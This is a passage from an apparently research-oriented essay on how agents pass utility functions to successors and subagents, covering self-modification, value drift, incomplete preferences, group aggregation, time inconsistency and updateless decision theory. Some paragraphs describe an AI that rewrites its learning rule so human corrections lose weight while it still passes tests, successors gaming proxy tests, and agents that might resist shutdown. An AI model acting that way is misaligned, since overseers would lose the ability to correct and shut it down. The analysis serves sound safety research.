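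In general, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ when valued at step 1. An ε-optimiser tolerates a loss of at most ε at step 1, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). If ε is 0, the limit is 0 at every step, which reproduces Everitt and colleagues' result. An ε-optimiser that cannot modify itself doesn't deteriorate like this, because the same policy must stay within ε of the best in every situation it meets.

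Heavier discounting speeds up the decay. If the tolerance is 1 per cent of the maximum, the loss can become total after about 458 steps when γ is 0.99, after 44 when it is 0.9, and after 7 when it is 0.5.

Imperfect knowledge has no such effect because the agent still optimises its own utility function perfectly. If that function is slightly wrong, the agent judges every rewrite by it and has no reason to make it worse, so the error is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. The second limit includes a factor of 2 because the agent may overrate the option it chooses and underrate the best one by the same amount.

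A loss can be very large even if it does not grow. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 prefers seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by good steps forever. Under the correct discount factor of 0.99, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

These limits rest on strong assumptions. As in Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can make any change to itself at any step, and modification independence holds. The agent also discounts exponentially and runs for ever, and no human operator corrects it. The limits also describe the worst case. Tětek and colleagues proved that some agents come close to them, but don't expect every agent to do so. Nothing in the model makes an ε-optimiser favour the disastrous series of rewrites, though it has no guarantee of avoiding them. How much this matters depends on whether the discounting reflects what the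 creator values. A creator that really discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step loses no more than ε, but one that cares about the distant future, and used discounting only to make planning manageable, could lose nearly everything it wanted.

### Improvements that stop an agent learning

An agent may also improve its fit to present data in a way that reduces its ability to learn from later data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* calls this danger the utility–learning tension.

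In the paper's example, a learner labels points on a line as plus or minus, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign at most once, so it can label two points in any way but cannot label three points plus, minus, plus. Polynomials of degree d can label any d + 1 points in every possible way, and d + 1 is called the family's VC dimension. A learner with polynomials of degree 9 can fit ten examples whatever their labels are, so a perfect fit is no evidence of how to label an eleventh point. Yet each extra degree may improve the fit to the existing examples, so a learner that values fit will keep raising the degree.

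The paper's main theorem is that the agent is guaranteed to learn well from enough data, whatever its source, if and only if the set of all predictors it could reach by modifying itself has a finite VC dimension. To keep the VC dimension finite, the paper proposes a two-gate rule, under which the agent may accept a change only if it reduces errors on separate test data by a set margin and keeps the VC dimension under a cap that depends on the amount of data. The margin also limits the number of changes. If the error rate starts at 0.30, can't go below 0.10, and has to fall by 0.02 each time, the agent can accept at most ten.

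The theorem gives a boundary but doesn't establish whether an agent will cross it. To prove that a utility-seeking agent does, the paper assumes a utility function that includes a bonus for capacity itself. The paper also acknowledges that modern neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case guarantees suggest. Its concern is an agent that keeps expanding based on limited evidence.

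An agent that loses the ability to learn keeps its utility function, but its goals will differ from its creator's if the creator meant it to learn part of the goal later, or if the creator changes its mind. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes an agent that learns from both task rewards and human corrections. If corrections tend to lower its reward, the agent may edit its learning rule until they have almost no weight. It keeps improving at its task and passing familiar tests, but the same amount of correction changes it less and less. An agent with too much capacity can become similarly hard to correct by memorising each correction as a special case without changing the rest of its behaviour.

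### Errors over many generations

How far drift goes over a series of successors depends on what each one is compared with. As an illustration, suppose each generation keeps 0.98 of its parent's agreement with the original goal, and the errors are independent. After 35 generations the remaining agreement is

0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49

Although each parent made a successor that was 98 per cent faithful, the last successor has lost half of the goal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the same argument about AI systems that build their successors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In his example, an alignment method starts out 99.9 per cent accurate. Compounded over 500 generations, its accuracy would fall to about 61 per cent.

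The multiplication assumes that a later error never undoes an earlier one. If the goal were a set of separate yes-or-no preferences, each with a 2 per cent chance of flipping in every generation, some would flip back, and about 62 per cent would match the original after 35 generations. Errors that all go in the same direction could do more damage than independent ones.

If the creator instead compares every generation with the original and accepts only those whose agreement with it is at least 0.98, the 35th generation is held to the same standard as the first, and errors can't accumulate beyond that limit. This requires a record of the original goal and a test that still works on more capable successors, which may be difficult when the creator can't predict what they will do. If the test is a proxy, successors may also learn to pass it without sharing the goal.

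The first case resembles a shop in which each courier trains the next, a chain of managers who each pass on their own understanding of the owner's wishes, or an AI system that rewrites itself and lets the latest version judge the next rewrite. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports unintended changes of this general kind in language-model agents that keep learning from their own experience.

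A shop that trains every courier from the same manual resembles the second case, as does a developer who tests each new model against the same written specification. Natural selection also resembles it for traits that matter to survival, because every generation has to survive in the environment, however well its parents did. Many real processes mix the two cases. For example, a developer may keep the specification fixed but use the previous model to judge whether the new one meets it, so errors in that judgment can still pass from one generation to the next.

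## The case that there is no single utility function to pass on

The arguments about inheritance, deliberate divergence and value drift all assume that the creator has one utility function, but many creators are groups. A government acts for millions of people, and a shop may have two owners who want different things. If the owners disagree about how much broken parcels matter, no courier can share both their utility functions, and it isn't obvious that the shop has one of its own. Some researchers think that a single human mind or AI system is also made up of parts with different goals.

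### Preferences with gaps

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires complete preferences, so for any two options, an agent must either prefer one or be exactly indifferent. People often do neither. Suppose a traveller can't choose between Cardiff and Bangkok. If she were indifferent, a £5 discount on the Cardiff trip would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, her preferences are incomplete.

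Decision theorists have long doubted that rational agents need complete preferences. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and Aumann, Bewley and Mandler all argued that rationality does not require completeness. The main argument for completeness is that an agent with gaps in its preferences can be exploited. The traveller might swap the discounted Cardiff trip for Bangkok, then swap Bangkok for Cardiff at full price, and end up £5 worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) credits Gustafsson with the most extensive version of this argument. It also cites a reply by Petersen, who proposed a rule for making choices over time that protects agents with incomplete preferences from such losses. The traveller could avoid this loss by never accepting a trip that is worse than one she has given up.

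*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) models an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee that swaps one pizza for another only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping. They will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But the first member vetoes a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second vetoes a swap from mushroom to pepperoni, so between those two the committee keeps whichever it has. Nobody can charge it for a series of swaps that ends where it began, because it accepts only swaps that leave no member worse off.

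Wentworth argues that a committee of this kind can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite set of options. The committee as a whole may have no utility function, even though each member has an ordinary one. He applies the model to financial markets, where what a market will buy or sell depends on which traders have become rich, and the rich ones won't hand their wealth back. Two markets with the same prices can therefore go on to make different trades. Wentworth also suspects that human minds are closer to a committee than to a single optimiser.

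The committee's preferences look stranger when it considers gambles. Suppose prize A is worth 4 to the first member and 0 to the second, prize B is worth 0 to the first and 4 to the second, and prize C is worth 1 to each. The committee has no preference between A and C, or between B and C. But an even chance of A or B is worth 2 to each member, so the committee unanimously prefers this gamble to C, although it prefers neither possible prize to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when the range of outcomes is rich enough, an agent with incomplete preferences must sometimes prefer a gamble in this way if it satisfies the independence condition. To avoid this, the paper gives up independence, so in its theory even the members' expected utilities no longer determine what the group prefers.

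### The pizza contract

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a committee would last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members can do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. In their example, David and John share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 5 |
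| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

John and David receive three offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new pizza. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom. But when they have mushroom, John vetoes anchovy, and when they have anchovy, David vetoes pepperoni. No utility function fits this pattern, because if "no preference" meant equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, although the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom. In Wentworth's earlier example, by contrast, pepperoni and mushroom could have had the same utility.

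Before any offers arrive, David and John can sign a contract. John promises not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Together they now have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

To see how much this helps, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. The table gives the chance, in 64ths, of ending up with each topping.

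| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage | Expected utility: David | Expected utility: John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 4 | 9 | 14 | 37 | 3.23 | 3.23 |
| Contract | 1 | 7 | 19 | 37 | 3.25 | 3.34 |
| Randomised contract | 1 | 9 | 17 | 37 | 3.28 | 3.28 |

David hardly gains from the plain contract, because he gets anchovy less often. If half of all offers were pepperoni and the rest were split evenly among the other toppings, signing would leave him worse off. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. In this case, John is always bound by his promise, while a random draw at signing binds David to his with probability 2/3. The chance of anchovy is then the same as it was with vetoes, and the only change is that a probability of 3/64 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them prefer.

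Wentworth and Lorell argue that a similar trick works whenever a group prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. If no such options exist, a utility function already fits the group's choices. They conclude that groups of this kind tend to become a single utility maximiser.

But their function only ranks outcomes that are certain. To rank gambles, David and John would also have to agree on how much each person's utility counts.

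### What the contract depends on

David and John need some way to enforce the contract. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David would rather break his promise and keep the anchovy, because he values anchovy at 3 and pepperoni at 2. John won't give up his own veto if he expects this.

The members also need foresight. In the example, they judge each swap only by the pizza it brings, yet they sign a contract for the sake of later swaps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this inconsistency and suggest it makes sense if a designer or evolution sets the members' preferences in advance. If the members also plan ahead while trading, the value of a pizza changes with time and new information. Mushroom is valuable when vegetarians are likely to offer sausage for it, and loses that value as time runs out. The contract then has to specify how the members will respond to new information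 instead of fixing one ranking.

The argument also assumes that David and John expect the same offers and that their bargaining doesn't break down. Wentworth and Lorell list these assumptions as possible weaknesses and present their argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous. They also tease economists who believe that real markets have no single utility function, saying that if this is true, someone could make money by arranging the missing contracts. Perhaps someone could, but the cost of writing and enforcing such contracts could also explain why nobody has arranged them.

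The dispute matters for AI safety because Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) suggests training AI agents to have incomplete preferences so that people can still shut them down. An agent that was merely indifferent about shutdown might start to resist it after a small change in what it stood to gain. A gap in its preferences, like the one the £5 discount fails to close for the traveller, would be less fragile. But if agents tend to complete their preferences, this safeguard could disappear.

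Defenders of incomplete preferences can reply that an agent may have gaps in its preferences without having members who veto its choices. It may just lack the information or time to compare two options. Such an agent doesn't have to keep its current pizza whenever it has no preference. It can compare whole plans, pick one that makes mushroom less likely, and accept anchovy along the way without preferring anchovy to mushroom. On this view, David and John lose out because of their vetoes rather than the gaps in their preferences.

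This reply seems right, although an agent that follows such a plan will behave for a while much like one with complete preferences. It could still resolve the same gap in its preferences differently next time. The case for completion is therefore strongest for groups whose members have vetoes and can make binding agreements, and weaker for a single agent that can't compare all its options.

### The successor a group would build

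Suppose David and John build a robot to choose their pizzas for them. They want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that no other policy could improve on for one of them without making things worse for the other. If they have the same beliefs, a result that goes back to the economist John Harsanyi says that the robot should maximise

w₁·U₁ + w₂·U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are their utility functions and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. This is because David and John can also choose between policies at random, which makes the set of expected utilities open to them convex, with no dents in its edge. Every point on the outer edge is then the best one for some pair of weights.

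With equal weights, the robot ranks the toppings by the sums in the first pizza table, which gives the same order as the plain contract. If David's utility counts double, pepperoni and anchovy both score 7, so the robot is indifferent between them. The randomised contract is one way to break the tie. In both cases the robot's utility function differs from both creators'. Each creator may suffer a loss by his own function, but they accept this because having no agreement would be worse.

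Fixed weights no longer work when the creators have different beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. An even split is worth 20 to each. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each of them expects

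0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

They don't care about the colour itself. The policy is a bet on it, and each of them expects to win.

No fixed weights can give both Alice and Bob 27. If Alice's share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always splits the cake. If her share is above 2/3, the robot always gives her the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Bob always gets it. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, the robot can break ties by colour, but one of them still expects no more than 20.

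Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal robot has to do two things. It must use each creator's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that creator. It must also multiply each creator's initial weight by the probability which that creator gave to what the robot has since observed. Suppose two equally weighted creators give heads probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After the coin lands heads, their weights are in the ratio

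0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1 = 9 : 1

If they make the same predictions about a second toss and it lands tails, the weights are equal again.

The same calculation determines who gets the cake. When the robot sees red, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and splitting it scores 20, so Alice gets it all. A smaller disagreement still changes the weights but may not change the decision. If Alice and Bob had given red probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, giving Alice the whole cake would have scored only 18, and the robot would have split it.

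After a long run of heads, the robot's priorities have changed exactly as both creators agreed, though someone who met it then might think that its values had drifted and that it had stopped caring about one of them. Critch points out that the rule has the same form as Bayesian updating, the standard way of revising beliefs in light of evidence, except that it also revises whose utility matters. He suggests that a change in priorities might feel to such an agent like discovering the answer to a moral question.

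Critch and Russell (2017) note in *Servant of Many Masters* that the arrangement helps only if the creators will still uphold it once the robot has settled their bets. A creator who has lost may want to back out. The theorem also assumes that both creators know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may prefer to buy his information instead of betting against him. Creators could also lie about their beliefs or utilities to get a better deal. Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee fairness either, since a robot that ignores Bob completely can be Pareto-optimal.

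### Subagents defined by their options

If a creator may have no utility function, it would help to define a subagent without mentioning one. Garrabrant does this in *Subagents of Cartesian Frames* by looking only at what agents can do. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of an agent's options and a column for each way the environment might be. Each cell gives the resulting world. Roughly, one agent is a subagent of another if the first agent's choices help determine what the second does.

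The definition covers a member of a team, such as a football player. It also covers an agent that has made a commitment, because ruling out an option deletes a row and leaves a more limited version of the original agent. When John gives up a veto, he replaces himself with a subagent in this sense. Garrabrant considers both to be cases of one concept. In early drafts of *Embedded Agency*, he used "subagent" in the titles of both the components section and the successors section.

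In one of his examples, Alice can choose cake, choose pie or leave the decision to Bob.

| Alice's option | If Bob would choose cake | If Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| Choose cake | Cake | Cake |
| Choose pie | Pie | Pie |
| Leave it to Bob | Cake | Pie |

As a team, Alice and Bob have only two options, cake and pie. Alice belongs to the team, so she is a subagent of it. But if she commits to never leaving the decision to Bob, she has the same two options as the team, so the team also counts as a subagent of Alice.

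Garrabrant defines the relation between part and whole precisely and proves, for example, that a subagent of a subagent is a subagent of the original agent. But a frame doesn't include what an agent wants, so two couriers with the same van and the same roads have the same frame even if one of them likes to damage parcels.

### Agents made of other agents

Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, makes a similar criticism: Cartesian frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He wants a theory of agents composed of other agents, such as companies made up of departments and departments made up of people. He sets three requirements:

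- The theory should describe the whole and its parts as the same kind of object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- It should be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and wholes that gain power at the expense of their parts.
- Its objects should have something like goals and beliefs.

Kulveit compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a great deal but had no common mathematics. He describes what a theory should do but does not offer one.

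In a comment on the post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a small model of when a group has an intention. Two agents each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. A choice counts as intentional if it is the single best choice for some beliefs and some utility function. Tossing a coin can be intentional for one agent, for instance if it believes that an opponent will anticipate any definite choice. But two tosses can't be intentional for the pair, because their expected utility is the average over four results, and the pair could do at least as well by picking the best of the four directly.

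*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) comes closer to what Kulveit asked for, because it represents both a whole agent and its parts as probability distributions over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it prefers outcomes it considers more likely. To combine agents, Lee and colleagues raise each agent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the agents' results for each outcome, and rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

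They then ask when every member gains by joining. Suppose two equally weighted agents both give outcome A a probability of 0.9. The first gives B 0.08 and C 0.02, and the second swaps these two values. Their combination gives A about 0.918 and B and C about 0.041 each. Each member's expected utility rises from about −0.375 to −0.360, because their disagreement partly cancels out, which leaves more probability for the outcome they both favour.

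Lee and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with only two outcomes. The combined probability then lies between the members' own. If both favour heads, the one that gives heads the higher probability loses, and if they favour different sides, both lose. They also prove that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person might gain from joining a hard-working team while the part of them that wants to sleep loses.

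Another of their theorems shows that any agent in their model can be split into any number of different parts that combine to give exactly the same behaviour. This makes it harder to single out one set of parts as the subagents of a neural network. Lee and colleagues accept that the parts need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a network, so describing a network as a committee doesn't show that it contains separate subagents.

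In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use a more practical test. A group counts as one agent if treating it as goal-directed correctly predicts what it does, including how it responds when someone changes its circumstances. They apply this to a common design for learning systems, in which a "critic" tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" chooses the action with the highest prediction. Neither maximises the reward itself, but the paper proves that, in a one-step version, the two together behave as a single agent that does. An agent can therefore have a clear utility function that none of its parts shares.

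They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent with its own utility function. They compared these predictions with a baseline that always predicted the original levels.

| Voting rule | Change in prediction error compared with the baseline |
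|---|---|
| Voters pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The simulation is a simple proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose the form of the countries' utility functions. But it suggests that a group can have a utility function to a greater or lesser degree, depending on how it makes decisions. A country that follows the median vote could give an envoy roughly the utility function it already acts on, whereas one that picks a dictator by lot would first have to decide what the envoy should want.

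## Whether the creator's own preferences stay consistent over time

A creator with a single, complete set of preferences can still be hard to serve, because those preferences may change over time. The argument for passing on a utility function assumes that the creator judges the whole future by one standard. Both Hibbard and Everitt et al. built this assumption into their proofs, partly by having their agents discount the future at a constant rate. Without it, a subagent whose utility function matches its creator's preferences today may not match them tomorrow.

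An agent is dynamically consistent if it carries out the plan it earlier judged best. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2025) describes this as actual behaviour matching planned behaviour at each later decision. The plan can depend on circumstances, so a traveller who plans to take the bus if it rains, and then does so, is consistent. If the traveller learns something the plan did not allow for, such as a bus strike, they can change course without being inconsistent.

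### A creator that cannot wait

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that people will generally abandon the plan that looks best to them today, even if nothing unexpected happens. They do so because they care less about things the further away they are in time. If someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, that reason stays the same as the date approaches. But if they care more about the champagne just because the date is closer, their preferences change as time passes.

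Suppose a creator halves the value of anything it will not receive immediately. On Monday, it can plan to receive either 10 units of a good on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday.

| Day of judgement | Value of 10 on Tuesday | Value of 15 on Wednesday | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 7.5 | Wait for the 15 |
| Tuesday | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

On Monday the creator plans to wait, but on Tuesday it takes the 10. Economists call this pattern present bias.

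Impatience alone doesn't cause the problem. If the creator halved the value of a good for each day of delay, the two options would be worth 5 and 3.75 on Monday, and 10 and 7.5 on Tuesday. The creator would plan on Monday to take the 10 and would still choose it on Tuesday. Strotz proved that plans are consistent in his model only if the discount rate is constant, which keeps the relative weight of any two dates the same.

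A creator that doesn't foresee its change of mind will see no need for a subagent. One that does foresee it knows that, without a subagent, it will end up with the 10 on Tuesday, which on Monday it values at only 5. A subagent that waits would bring it 7.5, so on Monday the creator would pay up to 2.5 for one. Strotz calls this strategy precommitment. He gives the example of actors who hire firms to manage their money, though he adds that such firms may have more important functions.

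If no such subagent is available, the creator can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan among those it will actually follow. Suppose someone offers it 6 units on Monday in place of both later options. It would like to refuse, because its favourite plan is worth 7.5, but it knows it won't stick to that plan and will end up with an outcome worth 5, so it accepts the 6. Although this creator never breaks a plan, it would still have given up some units for a subagent that could wait.

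### Whose utility function the waiting subagent has

If the creator tries to pass on its preferences by copying the rule "halve everything that is not immediate" into a subagent, the subagent would still take the 10 on Tuesday, just as the creator would. The word "immediate" causes the same problem as "my" did for Alice and her clone, because what it refers to depends on when someone uses it.

The remedy is again a fixed description. If the rule is "halve everything that comes after Monday", the subagent still values the options at 5 and 7.5 on Tuesday, and it waits. This subagent has inherited the utility function the creator had on Monday. From Tuesday onwards, the rule halves every outcome still open, which only changes the scale, so a subagent that doesn't discount at all will make the same choices, even though the creator does discount.

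By Tuesday, though, the creator has a different utility function from its subagent. It now values the 10 at 2.5 more than the 15, and would give up as much as 2.5 to dismiss the subagent it appointed the day before. The appointment therefore works only if the creator can't easily reverse it. Whether the subagent has inherited its creator's utility function depends on which day's creator we compare it with.

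Strotz did not think there was a general answer to whose preferences should count. He wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate. In practice, he suggested trusting people's judgement about how to divide goods between future dates, as long as none of those dates is close. In the example this favours Monday's preferences, since on Monday the creator gives Tuesday and Wednesday equal weight. The creator would have agreed on Sunday or any earlier day. This seems a good reason to favour Monday's preferences, but it doesn't make Tuesday's preferences a mistake.

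Strotz also asked why people don't commit themselves more often. He answered that they are uncertain how their tastes and opportunities will change, so they will give something up to keep their options open. A subagent with the right utility function avoids part of this problem. Suppose the subagent learns on Tuesday that Wednesday's payment has fallen from 15 to 8. If it has strict orders to wait, it will get 8. If it has Monday's utility function, it will value Tuesday's 10 at 5 and Wednesday's 8 at 4, and take the 10.

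Hammond discusses the best-known story of precommitment, in which Odysseus sails past the Sirens. Sailors who pass near the Sirens' island hope to get home early, but the singing lures them ashore, where they die. A sailor who knows this can take a longer route and arrive late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus to have his crew block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He can then hear the Sirens and still get home early, because his crew act on the preferences he had when he gave the orders, even after those preferences change.

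Earlier economists, including Strotz, treated the story as an example of changing tastes, while Hammond treats it as one of someone discovering options and dangers missing from his picture of the world. A creator whose preferences will change needs a subagent that can resist the creator's later orders. But if the creator has only overlooked something, it needs a subagent that will tell it what it missed, and one that resists new orders could do harm.

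### Newcomb's problem and the successor that takes one box

An agent can also act against its earlier plans even though its utility function has not changed. This happens because of its decision procedure, the way it works out what would happen if it acted differently. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969.

In Newcomb's problem, as described in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

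Causal decision theory recommends the act that will cause the best outcome. The agent's choice can't affect what is already in the boxes, and taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one, so a causal decision theorist takes both. The predictor usually foresees this. An agent that takes both boxes therefore expects an average of

0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000

while an agent that takes one expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000.

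Before the prediction, the same causal decision theorist would want to commit itself to taking one box. Committing then would cause the predictor to fill the box, so the commitment would be worth up to $979,000. After the prediction, the agent wants money just as much, but its choice can no longer affect the contents of the box.

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show the same shift in an agent that is about to be copied. The two copies will then play a prisoner's dilemma, like the two robots that could each keep 1 unit of money (defect) or give the other 2 (cooperate). Under causal decision theory, the agent should reprogram itself to cooperate before it is copied, because this will cause both copies to cooperate. If it misses that chance, each copy will treat the other's choice as fixed and won't reprogram itself to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein say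 that the agent's preferences stay the same but its "optimization target" drifts.

A causal decision theorist that can build a successor will therefore not build another causal decision theorist. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the creator wants the successor to take one box if the predictor examines the successor after its design is fixed, because the design then affects the prediction. If the predictor instead examined only the creator beforehand and worked out what successor it would build, the creator regards the prediction as beyond its influence and wants the successor to take both boxes. Any agents that the successor builds will also treat the moment when the first creator wrote the successor's code as special.

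Soares and Fallenstein give an example of how this strange rule can be exploited. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent could protect itself by changing its code so that it would refuse. The researcher would foresee this change from the original code and leave the agent alone. But the agent treats whatever the researcher concludes from the old code as already beyond its control. If it expects the threat to come anyway, refusing looks $50 million more expensive than paying. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid the change that would have protected it.

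The successor that takes one box in Newcomb's problem has the same utility function as its creator, since both value only money. The creator could also have built a causal decision theorist with a different utility function, such as one that subtracts 2,000 whenever it takes both boxes. The predictor would fill the box for either successor. But if someone offered them two boxes with no predictor, the successor with the altered utility function would still leave $1,000 behind, while the other would take it. Changing how a successor decides can therefore bring the benefits of a commitment without the losses that can come from giving it a different goal.

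### Counterfactual mugging

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. The right policy can therefore require the agent to give money away when it knows it will get nothing back, whereas an agent that takes one box in Newcomb's problem usually gets the million.

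Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth 0. A creator that knew about the game would therefore want a subagent that pays. But once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $10 and brings nothing. Causal decision theory recommends refusing, and so does evidential decision theory, which picks the act that it would be the best news to have chosen.

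*Counterfactual Mugging*, the post that introduced the problem (with larger sums), rules out an explicit advance commitment, since the agent hears about the game only after the toss. The agent will also never meet the predictor again, so it can't pay in the hope of a better reputation.

The agent's beliefs about the coin are correct at every stage, so its inconsistency does not come from faulty learning. Learning and consistency ordinarily go together. For a standard model in which an agent receives a signal and then chooses, *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that the agent is dynamically consistent exactly when we can describe it as revising its beliefs by Bayes' rule, given some view, possibly mistaken, of how the signals arise. Consistency here means that the agent's preference between two options after a signal matches its earlier preference about what to do on receiving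 that signal, holding fixed what it gets after every other signal. In counterfactual mugging, this can't be held fixed, because what the agent does on heads determines what it gets on tails.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) to avoid such conflicts. A UDT agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations, so it pays the $10. It still uses evidence, since its plan can prescribe a different act for each observation, but it judges the plan by its prior, the probabilities it had before observing anything.

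The first version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. If π(o) is the act the agent takes on making observation o, then

π(o) = the act a that maximises E[U | π(o) = a]

where the expectation uses the prior. In counterfactual mugging, this compares $45 for paying on heads with 0 for refusing.

UDT 1.0 can fail when an agent has to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then chooses again. It knows the rules throughout, and someone tells it which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If the agent gives probability p to pressing green on the other attempt, its expected payoff is 10p dollars for green and 5(1 − p) dollars for red, so it presses red if p is below 1/3. An agent that expects itself to press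 red can therefore press red twice, although pressing green twice would have earned it twice as much.

Dai had assumed that choosing the best act for each observation would automatically produce the best overall plan. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* quotes his account of finding an apparent counterexample. His second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

π = the policy that maximises E[U | the agent follows π]

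In the button example, it compares the four possible policies, which pay 10, 5, 0 and 0, and presses green both times.

A creator that follows UDT has less reason to build a successor that decides differently, because it already does what it would have committed a successor to do. Demski and colleagues prove, under assumptions about fairness and coordination, that neither version strictly prefers to modify itself. But UDT doesn't resolve the conflict between Monday's and Tuesday's preferences, because it takes a fixed utility function as given.

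### Judging acts and judging policies

Causal decision theorists can accept nearly all of this and still recommend taking both boxes. On their view, which act is best now and which kind of agent to build are separate questions, so it isn't surprising that the answers differ. The philosopher Will MacAskill has pointed out that causal decision theorists can hold that defecting in a prisoner's dilemma is the right act and also that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates. It can be rational to turn yourself into almost anything if someone pays you enough, but the new version of you may still act irrationally.

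*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* similarly separates decision theory from cooperation with one's past self, and treats paying in such cases as the latter. This view is most attractive when the agent can plainly see the facts. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can see a million in the box. Wolfgang Schwarz objects that functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, treats this as irrelevant, because it considers only what would be in the box if the theory recommended one act or another.

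Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim, made by some defenders of taking both boxes, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. They agree that anyone can invent a problem that rewards a silly rule, such as choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that in Newcomb's problem, anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, however they reach that decision.

Demski has more recently argued against separating acts from policies, starting from what an agent is. We recognise an animal as an agent because a great many of its features work towards shared purposes. For example, a shark's skin helps it glide through water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Demski similarly thinks of an agent as a collection of decisions that share a purpose. Good advice should serve that purpose, so it should not set the agent's decisions against each other. If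 the agent's decisions all aim at having more money on average, advice to refuse on heads fails this test, because the agent would have paid to prevent itself from following it.

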